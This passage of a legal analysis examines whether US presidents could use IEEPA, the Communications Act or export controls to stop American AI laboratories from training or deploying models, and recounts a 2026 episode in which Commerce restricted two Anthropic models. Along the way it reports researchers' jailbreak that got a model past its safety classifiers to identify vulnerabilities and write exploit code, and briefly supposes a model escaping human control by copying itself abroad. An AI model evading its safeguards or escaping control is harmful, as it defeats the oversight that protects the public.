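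Challengers would gain little by arguing that a ban on Chinese AI products is a novel use of emergency powers. Presidents have used IEEPA to prohibit foreign transactions for decades, and the government has used it to ban Kaspersky's software and Chinese software in cars. That argument would help them much more against an order to an American company to stop training a model, because such an order has no obvious precedent.

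The government would reply that IEEPA contains the word "prohibit" but not "tariff". The reply is strong because the major questions doctrine applies to unclear grants of power, and a large effect does not by itself make a clear word unclear. Suppose a president declared an emergency over AI and prohibited imports of the most advanced chips, which American developers get mainly from Taiwan. The order would hurt the whole industry, but it would fit the words "prohibit" and "importation" exactly. If the president instead charged developers a fee on every imported chip, to slow them down and raise money, courts would almost certainly strike down the fee under the 2026 ruling, even though it is a milder measure than the ban.

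Whether IEEPA permits import quotas is less certain. Kagan wrote that it does. Kavanaugh agreed, but warned that Roberts's reasoning, taken at face value, would rule out quotas as well as tariffs, because both depend on the same two words in the statute and quotas can have larger effects.

The number of justices willing to apply the major questions doctrine to AI would depend on whether they saw the case as foreign or domestic. In a challenge to a ban on a Chinese product, there might be no more than three. Kagan's group thinks the doctrine is unnecessary, the dissenters would not use it in foreign affairs, and Roberts limited his answer on foreign affairs to tariffs. But Kavanaugh called himself a "strong proponent" of the doctrine in domestic cases, and pointed out that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. If he and the other dissenters thought an order presented as foreign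 policy was really regulating an American industry, they could join Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, also expects the decision to matter well beyond trade but considers the doctrine's future unsettled.

Kavanaugh also listed what the Court looks for when it applies the doctrine. One warning sign is the executive's use of an old statute to solve a new and different problem, especially if Congress has repeatedly declined to pass a law that would do the same thing. An order halting advanced AI would fit the first part of that description, because Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977. It fits the second part less well so far, because Sanders's bill has been in committee only since September, and a few months of inaction is weak evidence that Congress has declined to act.

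### A year in force

Trump announced the drug tariffs on February 1, 2025 and the worldwide ones on April 2. The drug tariffs on Chinese goods lasted about a year and the worldwide tariffs more than ten months, although the government was losing in court for most of that time. The trade court ruled against the government in May, but the Federal Circuit suspended that ruling on June 10 while it heard the appeal (Covington's *The Status of Recent Legal Challenges to the Trump IEEPA Tariffs* (2025)). The tariffs then stayed in place until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed* (2026)).

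Some challenges move faster. In 2020, judges blocked the TikTok and WeChat bans before they took effect. How soon a challenger gets relief depends largely on whether a court suspends the president's order during the case or suspends its own ruling against him. Delay would harm an AI developer more than it harmed importers, who could at least seek refunds. Vladeck called refunds the "$140-billion question," and the Supreme Court left it to others. A company would find it much harder to recover a year of research lost to an unlawful order.

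A president who loses in court can also try another statute. Shortly after the Supreme Court ruled, Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on imports from all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days (SCOTUSblog). The trade court ruled against that tariff too, and the Federal Circuit again paused the ruling, at least temporarily (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Temporarily Halts Ruling Against US Global Tariffs*).

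## Could IEEPA be used to stop an American company from training a model?

The president probably could not use IEEPA to stop an American company from training a model in the United States on computers it has paid for. No president has tried, so no court has ruled on the question. The closest cases concern American charities that the Treasury accused of funding terrorism. But judges read IEEPA broadly in those cases, and a president could use their reasoning to seriously disrupt an American AI laboratory.

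Suppose a president declares a national emergency over advanced AI and orders that nobody in the United States may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without a license. The order interrupts a training run in California by a laboratory with 100,000 H100 chips. The laboratory is a Delaware corporation, and Americans own nearly all of it. Like most companies of its size, it also has foreign ties. A Singaporean fund holds 4 percent of the shares, a Japanese bank has lent it money against some of the chips, German businesses pay to use its current model, several researchers are Canadian, and a Taiwanese factory makes its chips.

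### Does the threat come from abroad?

IEEPA covers only threats whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States, so whether it could be used to stop an American company from training a model depends a good deal on what threat the president names.

The president might fear that a foreign intelligence service will steal the finished model, or that terrorists abroad will use it to design a pathogen. Because the people who would do the harm are foreign, this threat easily meets IEEPA's foreign-source requirement. Biden's order on investment in China rested on similar reasoning. The laboratory would instead object to the remedy, arguing that better security or a ban on foreign accounts would deal with theft, and that stopping all large training runs goes much too far. The government could answer that preventing the training would leave no model to steal. If a court asked only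 for a "reasonable relation" between the measure and the emergency, as one did for Nixon's import surcharge, that answer would probably be enough.

If the president instead fears that the model will escape human control, halting training is an obvious remedy, but the threat no longer looks foreign because an American company would have created it in a California data center. Even if the model later copied itself to servers in other countries, the source of the threat would still be domestic.

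The president's lawyers would therefore probably describe a wider threat, such as a worldwide race to build AI that nobody can control, with leading developers in both the United States and China. IEEPA allows part of a threat's source to be American, as long as a substantial part is abroad. Judges seldom question a president's account of a threat, so this argument would have a fair chance. The laboratory could still ask how stopping its own work deals with the danger from Chinese developers. The president might say that he needed a halt at home to get China to agree to one, but the trade court rejected a similar bargaining argument when it ruled against the drug tariffs.

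### What is a foreign interest?

The laboratory's better defense is the requirement that a foreign country or national have "any interest" in the property the president regulates. Two federal appeals courts have considered what those words mean for an American organization. Both cases began in December 2001, when the Treasury froze the assets of Muslim charities after the September 11 attacks.

Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, argued that no foreigner could have an interest in its property because an American corporation is an American citizen and owns its own property. In the Seventh Circuit's *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that the charity was American, although two of its three directors were foreign. He rejected the rest of the argument because IEEPA's reach depends on how assets "could be controlled and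 used", not just on who legally owns them. If Osama bin Laden had put his money into an Illinois trust to buy weapons for al-Qaeda, he wrote, an American bank would own the money but al-Qaeda would benefit from it. Global Relief spent its money abroad for the benefit of non-citizens, so IEEPA covered its assets.

The ruling was narrower than that reasoning might suggest. The court refused to lift the freeze early in the lawsuit and left open whether the charity supported terrorism. Easterbrook added that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically make money subject to a freeze. Judge Richard Cudahy agreed with the result but warned that the idea of an "interest" might be "tenuous" in some cases and had to be applied carefully.

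The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, argued that a foreign interest must be one that a court would enforce. In *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft* (2003), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. It found no limit in the words "any interest" and accepted the Treasury's definition, "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Unlike the Seventh Circuit, it also reviewed the evidence. It found that the foundation raised money for Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, and had received funds from Hamas officials, so Hamas had an interest in its assets. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

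The Treasury's definition, read literally, could cover almost any large American business, since nearly all have some foreign shareholder, supplier or customer. The laboratory could argue that courts now defer less to agencies, but this might not help much, because Congress expressly authorized the executive to define IEEPA's terms and judges still respect such definitions within limits.

The facts of the two cases help the laboratory more. In both, the government said that the foreigners who benefited from the money were connected to the threat. The Singaporean fund has no connection to hackers or runaway AI. IEEPA's text does not expressly require such a connection, but if none were needed, the foreign-interest requirement would exclude very little. Congress left TWEA's power over domestic transactions out of IEEPA, and a court that treated every company with a foreign shareholder as foreign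 property would restore much of it. Judges would probably want clearer statutory language before doing that, especially after *Learning Resources*.

### Testing the laboratory's foreign ties

Each of the laboratory's foreign ties gives the president some power over it, though usually not over the training run.

| Foreign tie | What the foreigner clearly has an interest in | What an order could most safely stop |
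|---|---|---|
| Singaporean shareholder | Its shares and dividends | New share purchases and dividend payments |
| Japanese lender | The debt and the chips that secure it | Further loans and the use of those chips |
| German customers | Their contracts and any access they have paid for | Sales to them |
| Canadian researchers | Their pay and stock options | Payments to them |
| Taiwanese chipmaker | Undelivered chips and unpaid bills | Further deliveries |

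The bank loan creates the greatest risk because it gives the lender a legal claim on chips that the laboratory is using. Suppose the loan covers 30,000 of the laboratory's 100,000 chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed, all the chips together would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. If the president barred use of the mortgaged chips, the remaining 70,000 would need about 410 days, so the laboratory could still finish the model, about four months later. It could also end the foreign interest by repaying the loan, unless the president had forbidden that too.

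The shareholder's interest is less direct. A fund that holds 4 percent of a company does not own 4 percent of its servers, but it will profit if the new model sells well, and the government could call that an indirect interest. The Treasury's own sanctions practice is a good argument against that claim. When people under sanctions own part of a company, the Treasury normally treats the company's property as blocked only if they own at least half of the company, which is far more than 4 percent.

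The government might also extend Easterbrook's reasoning to the laboratory's customers, arguing that if millions of foreigners will use the new model, the laboratory is training it partly for the benefit of non-citizens, just as Global Relief spent its money for them. But the charity gave its money away abroad, whereas the laboratory hopes to profit from the model and will give foreign customers only what they pay for. By the same argument, a president could stop an aircraft manufacturer from designing a plane because foreign airlines might buy it.

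The foreign researchers and chipmaker add little to the case that a foreigner has an interest in the model. Global Relief was not a foreign corporation even though two of its three directors were foreign, so a Canadian engineer's work on a model presumably does not make it foreign property. The Taiwanese chipmaker has no evident interest in a chip after delivering it and being paid.

### Can the president stop research that involves no sale?

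IEEPA can apply to a training run even when a company runs its own code on its own chips and buys or sells nothing. Section 1702 covers the "use" of property and the exercise of "any right" over it, as well as transactions. Section 1702 therefore lets the president forbid a company to use a machine, but only if a foreigner has an interest in it.

A more drastic order would block the whole company. *Charity's Fate Seen as Test of Wider War on Terror* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2003) describes the Holy Land Foundation nearly two years after the government froze its bank accounts and locked its possessions, "from computers to potted plants", in storerooms. The foundation's only remaining activity was a lawsuit to recover $5 million. An AI laboratory in that position could not pay its staff or its electricity bill, so its research would stop even if the order did not mention training. The laboratory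 could ask the Treasury to license particular payments or to reconsider, under procedures described in the Justice Department's brief in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*.

The Treasury would need a reason to block the company. Under Bush's 2001 order, it could block organizations that were controlled by terrorists, acted for them, supported them, or were "otherwise associated" with them. A president could write similar terms for AI, covering companies that give technological support to foreign hackers. A laboratory that knowingly sold hackers a model would be at risk, but one whose model they stole should be safe, because the victim of a theft does not support the thief in any ordinary sense.

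But a company can suffer serious harm before the government reaches a final decision. IEEPA lets the president block property during an investigation, provided there is a foreign interest in it. The Treasury froze Global Relief's assets ten months before it formally named the charity a terrorist organization. A laboratory whose assets were frozen could fall far behind its competitors, even if it eventually won.

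### What the Institute for Law & AI concluded

The most detailed study of these powers is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization. It examines how far existing law would let the government track and license AI chips and the creation and distribution of advanced models. Bullock and colleagues' short answer was that the government could not run a comprehensive system without new legislation. They considered IEEPA one of the more promising partial tools and expected that presidents might use it further.

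Bullock and colleagues give two examples of what IEEPA might support. The government could require foreign companies to take safety measures before selling access to their models in the United States, or require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Both set conditions on cross-border sales. They also list the licensing of model creation among IEEPA's possible uses, but their only detailed example on that subject is the 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers. They do not suggest that a president could use IEEPA to make an American company stop training. They also consider it unclear whether the informational-materials exception would prevent controls on sending model weights overseas.

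They give three reasons why the cloud proposal met so little legal resistance: presidents have more authority over foreigners than over Americans, Trump had already used IEEPA in a similar way, and both parties wanted to keep advanced AI from China. None of these would help a president much in halting training at home. *Learning Resources* has since given presidents more reason for caution.

Conditions on foreign sales could still affect domestic research. The president could offer a company an export license on the condition that it pause training, and a company that earned a large share of its revenue abroad might well accept. If it sued instead, the government would have to explain why a training pause in California was a condition on foreign sales rather than a domestic rule that IEEPA does not authorize.

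### The constitutional claims

The laboratory's lawyers would probably begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him 6–3, largely because no statute authorized the seizure. In a concurrence whose framework courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

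Global Relief also relied on *Youngstown*, and it lost because Bush had acted under IEEPA, not on his own authority. The training case would therefore depend on whether IEEPA covers the order. If the laboratory showed that no foreigner had an interest in the training run, the president would have to rely, as Truman did, on his own constitutional powers to regulate a domestic business. His position might be even weaker than Truman's, because Congress deliberately limited IEEPA to foreign interests.

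#### Free speech

A free speech claim would be weaker, though Bullock and colleagues note that courts have treated source code as protected expression and struck down export rules on encryption software in the 1990s. The best-known of those decisions, from the appeals court for the western states in 1999, is a less secure precedent than it appears, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. Bullock and colleagues also think the government may have a better argument for restricting weights than other code, because people cannot read them.

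A training halt is even less like a restriction on speech, since it stops a company from running machines before it has anything to publish. The company could argue that forbidding people to produce information suppresses it as effectively as forbidding them to publish it. A court would probably treat a limit on computing power as a rule about conduct and uphold it unless it was far broader than necessary. The president would have much more trouble defending an order that banned models because of the opinions they might express.

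The government could not rely much on its victory over the Holy Land Foundation. The D.C. Circuit rejected that charity's First Amendment claims because there is no constitutional right to fund terrorists. That reasoning would not easily extend to training a large model, which is currently lawful.

#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment would give the laboratory some procedural protection if the president singled it out and blocked its property. In 2002 the Treasury gave the Holy Land Foundation 31 days to respond to new evidence before again designating it a terrorist organization. The D.C. Circuit held that this satisfied due process. It also held that the foundation had no right to question witnesses or to see classified evidence, which the judges could read privately.

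The Seventh Circuit also held that the Treasury did not have to give Global Relief notice before freezing its assets, because a warning would let an enemy move money out of the country. That reason is weaker for a data center with 100,000 chips, although a company could easily send a copy of a model's weights abroad.

Some courts have been stricter about freezes. According to the Charity & Security Network, which follows such cases, a judge held that the Treasury's freeze on the assets of KindHearts, another American Muslim charity, was a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment. In 2011 the appeals court for the western states upheld the terrorist designation of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, but held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing its assets. That ruling binds federal judges in California, so it would help the laboratory if the president froze all its property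 there.

These protections would do less against a general ban on training above 10²⁷ operations. Courts normally require individual hearings when the government singles somebody out, but not when it makes a general rule, so the president could avoid most of the procedural claims by not naming a company.

#### Takings

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The laboratory would have to bring this claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but would not restart the training run. In Global Relief's case, the Seventh Circuit said the charity could seek compensation if the freeze proved invalid but would have no grievance if it was lawful.

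The laboratory would probably lose a takings claim over a temporary halt. It would keep its chips and could use them for smaller models. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that barring landowners around Lake Tahoe from building anything for 32 months was not automatically a taking.

### Could the president use the Communications Act instead?

The president could avoid IEEPA's foreign requirements by using section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which does not require a foreign threat or a foreign interest. Section 706, codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606 (*Title 47—Telecommunications*), treats radio and wires differently.

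The president can use the radio powers after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality. If he thinks it necessary for national security or defense, he can shut down any radio station. He can also shut down any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". He can have the equipment removed, or have a government department take it over and pay compensation.

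The president has similar powers over facilities for wire communication, but only if he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States. An ordinary national emergency declaration over AI would give him the radio powers but not the wire powers. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would constrain a president, so this restriction may be weaker than it sounds.

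#### What presidents have used it for

The radio powers come from the Radio Act of 1912. Opderbeck writes in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* that Woodrow Wilson used the act to put all American radio stations under the Navy during the First World War. *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States*, a government legal opinion from June 1941, described section 706 as letting the president close or take over any radio station in a national emergency.

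Franklin Roosevelt relied on the section three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. His order, the White House's *Radio stations* (1941), set rules for using, controlling and closing stations. The following month, Congress added the wire powers. According to a committee report, the U.S. Congress' *Powers of President*, the president would have much the same power over wires in war or threatened war as he already had over radio. Roosevelt made rules for telephone and telegraph facilities in *Executive Order 9089* (1942). Truman revoked both orders in 1947.

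Congress rewrote the radio powers in October 1951 so that the president could close any transmitter that could help an enemy navigate. The statute's wording about navigational aids comes from this change. In December, Truman issued *Executive Order 10312*, which provided for emergency control of radio stations. The resulting plan was called CONELRAD, short for "control of electromagnetic radiation".

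Bullock and colleagues wrote that the radio subsection "has never been utilized". These orders seem to contradict that, if making rules for stations counts as using the subsection. But no president appears to have used it against computers.

#### Does it reach a data center?

Bullock and colleagues thought that the radio powers might technically cover many computers, because they can emit radiation in the listed range and serve as navigational aids. They doubted that a court would accept this argument and rated the section "unlikely to be used". They added that the section might not cover some data centers, because those centers send and receive data through optical fiber.

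The 1951 amendment makes the argument seem weaker still. Congress had in mind transmitters that an enemy could use to navigate. A server gives off some stray radio waves, but nobody five miles away can navigate by them. An AI model may be able to plan a route, but it doesn't work as a radio beacon. After *Learning Resources*, few judges would be likely to read a phrase about navigation as a power to close the AI industry.

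The wire powers are a better fit because data centers connect to the internet by cable. In 2010 a Senate committee, which Opderbeck quotes, understood section 706 as letting the president take over wire communications and "shut a network down". The committee was less sure that he could give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as one that runs a power plant. An AI laboratory is arguably outside that sector too, because although it uses communications networks, its main work during a training run is calculation.

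Closing only the laboratory's outside connections would not necessarily stop the training. Customers would lose access to its current model, but chips in the same building could still exchange data. The president would have to treat the whole data center as a communications facility to switch off the chips.

Scholars disagree about how much power the section gives over the internet. Opderbeck warned that if the Federal Communications Commission gained broad authority over internet providers, the president might gain broad emergency powers over them too. In January 2025, an appeals court rejected the commission's most recent attempt to regulate broadband in that way, which weakens this argument. According to Georgetown Law's summary of her article, Laura West considers existing law wholly inadequate for shutting down computers or networks during a massive cyberattack.

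Matthew Conaty is more worried, and predicts in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* that courts would defer to a president who called his actions essential to national security. Conaty studied a different subsection, which lets the president give some messages priority in wartime, but the wire powers depend on the same undefined word, "war". Courts might therefore be reluctant to contradict a president who proclaimed a threat of war with China. They would still have to decide whether a data center is a wire facility, which is an ordinary question about what a statute means.

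The fines are also small. A company that willfully disobeys an order under section 706 faces a maximum fine of $5,000, unless it intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A laboratory spending a billion dollars on a training run could easily afford that. Its executives, however, could face up to a year in prison.

### Which orders would be easiest to defend?

An order against foreign investors would probably have the firmest legal basis. Any shares the Singaporean fund buys are foreign property, and IEEPA has no exception for such a purchase. The president would need to connect the investment to the threat, perhaps by finding that shareholders could learn the laboratory's secrets. He could then forbid new purchases or freeze the shares the fund already holds. Neither measure would stop a laboratory from training a model if it could raise the money from Americans.

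A German company's subscription to an American model is plainly a transaction with a foreign interest, so the president could use IEEPA to forbid it or require a license. The main doubt is whether the model's answers count as exempt informational materials. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government used export-control powers in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using one of its models, so that order did not test the question.

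The president would find it harder to stop a laboratory from releasing its weights abroad. He could try to block a private sale of the weights to a foreign company, since that is a transaction, subject to the informational-materials exception. But a laboratory that publishes its weights free on the internet makes no deal with a particular foreigner, and Americans can download the same file. In practice, a ban on foreign release would therefore be a ban on publication, which would give the laboratory its best First Amendment argument.

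An order to halt purely domestic training would be the hardest to defend. If the company has paid for its chips and borrowed only from Americans, the president would have to persuade a court that a foreign minority shareholder or customer has an interest in computers and a model that neither owns. He could cite the broad definition of "interest" in the Holy Land case, but the court there had evidence that Hamas had both funded the charity and received money from it. A court would probably refuse to extend that reasoning to an ordinary American business.

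## What has the government used against American AI developers instead?

The government has used statutes that do not require an emergency declaration. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make American developers report their largest training runs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter using export-control law to bar foreigners from two models made by Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind Claude. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, which took a leading American model off the market within hours. The Pentagon has also used procurement law to label the company a supply-chain risk. None of these measures prohibited anyone from training a model.

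### Biden's reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI, told the commerce secretary to collect continuing reports from companies training or planning to train dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe the training, their defenses against theft, who held the model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

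The duty applied even when there was no foreign customer, shareholder or threat. It covered an American company training a model on its own chips, which IEEPA probably doesn't cover.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for the military. The act lets the president put defense orders first and lets the government demand information from industry. Officials have long used the second power to survey military suppliers, and the Biden administration treated the AI reports as a survey of this kind.

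Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that this stretched the act. They argued that its surveys are meant to establish whether the country can make what its defense needs, but Biden's order set up permanent supervision of a commercial product. The objection is weaker for questions about chips and clusters, which bear on industrial capacity, than for questions about safety tests. The government could still defend the safety questions by answering that a military planning to buy AI needs to know whether it is reliable. No court decided the matter before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports required by the order, like the proposed reports on foreign cloud customers, would have given officials only information.

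### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable, the public version, had classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, as Reddie recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

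At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

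Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. BIS informs one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or publication. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer. Commerce had not previously used one to cut off every foreigner or to control access to an AI model.

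### Why Americans lost access too

The export rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, plus companies and other bodies organized abroad. The restriction therefore covered a Canadian student in Boston, a bank in Frankfurt, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. A billing address or an internet connection can suggest where customers are, but not their nationality, and any mistake could have been an unlicensed export. The company therefore disabled both models for all users that evening but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

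An IEEPA order against foreign accounts could easily have the same result. A laboratory that already verified its customers' identities, as BIS wanted cloud providers to do in 2024, could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. A know-your-customer rule would in that way protect a company's domestic business, but it would also make a ban on foreigners easier to enforce.

### How the controls ended

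On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license. It also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but kept the restriction on Fable 5.

OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 at the time, and limited it to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was only asked to limit access, but it had just seen Commerce impose restrictions on a competitor.

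Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. According to Sobhan, Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to some future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power.

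The 18-day restriction led the company to make commitments to Commerce about unreleased models, though no regulation required it to. Commerce may be able to hold the company to these commitments just by threatening to restore the license requirement.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The government never published its evidence. Its account of events comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose version Rozenshtein summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Sacks, a credible partner showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Commerce then used export controls as a last resort.

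Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it uncovered as minor. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the test is specific, and other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat it. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable alone did little to keep the technique from attackers.

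Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the better argument for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials think foreigners may be gaining a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. That makes sense when a few days of access could do lasting damage, but it does not explain why the letter did not tell Anthropic specifically what the danger was, which the company needed to know to fix it.

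Some observers suspected a vendetta, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restriction. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion somewhat, because it suggests officials were worried about this class of model, not just one company.

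### Did export law allow it?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and each has a gap. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technologies essential to national security. The U.S. Code expressly permits interim controls under this section "by informing a person that a license is required", so the private letter was a lawful way to impose them. But the section covers only technology that agencies have identified through a joint process, which must include a public comment period. No agency appears to have put Fable or Mythos through that process in the three days after their release. The government's best reply may be that Commerce asked for comments on AI in general in 2018, when it was considering which technologies to treat as emerging.

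The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines such use narrowly, as work on military items in support of an armed service's intelligence organization. Chinese military hackers might well want Mythos, but the rule is much harder to apply to a hospital in Norway. If BIS did apply it there, the rule's terms would require BIS to begin with a presumption against granting the license.

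The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported abilities provide some factual basis for the finding of a military-intelligence risk, but considers a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

#### Is using a model an export?

A larger doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user sends a question and receives an answer. BIS's opinions from 2009 to 2014 treat such access as outside the agency's rules. Those opinions also cast doubt on BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips.

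For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as exporting it to their home countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model releases neither. The rule expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

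That exclusion matters because Commerce might argue that chats with Fable are controlled releases, since foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers. This practice, called distillation, does happen, and Anthropic has complained of it. But if the chance of reconstructing source code from object code does not make sharing the object code a controlled release, the chance of distillation probably does not make every chat with Fable one.

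Rozenshtein suggests a better theory for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled cyber weapon might itself count as technology. The user receives that answer, so the difficulty about release disappears. But this theory supports controls on dangerous answers, and the letter named whole models. To justify blocking recipes and legal research as well, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the dangerous answers.

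#### The exception follows from IEEPA

Section 4817(b)(4) of the U.S. Code bars the secretary from using that subsection to control any technology described in IEEPA's list of exceptions, which includes informational materials. Someone challenging the letter could therefore argue that Fable's answers are informational materials, as a user of a banned Chinese chatbot could. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the exception as a limit on IEEPA but not on export controls, which is not quite right for this letter.

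The argument might fail, because IEEPA's exception does not cover certain exports that older export law controlled, and the limit in section 4817 does not apply to Lutnick's second ground. But using export law instead of declaring an emergency does not entirely free the government from the exception.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the letter in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, and it also raised the informational-materials point. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a judge to stop. No court appears to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

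### The voluntary framework of June 2

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to signal a gentler approach. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency's director decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

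R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, says this order bars any mandatory licensing of frontier models and that the Anthropic letter amounts to the licensing system the order disclaimed. The criticism is fair as policy but overstates the order's legal effect. Section 3(c) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says only that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so it does not prohibit one based on another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers and denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court.

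Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement under ECRA without violating the order. Anthropic had also done much of what the framework calls for, giving officials a preview and working with them on risks before the release. Cooperating did not protect Anthropic, so other developers may reasonably wonder what they would gain by volunteering.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a defense procurement law, section 3252 of title 10, as Parloff notes in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic in August, according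 to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). When that article was published, the federal appeals court in Washington had not yet decided a narrower case Anthropic had filed over a different rule that the Pentagon was using to apply the same label.

### Why export controls no longer need an emergency

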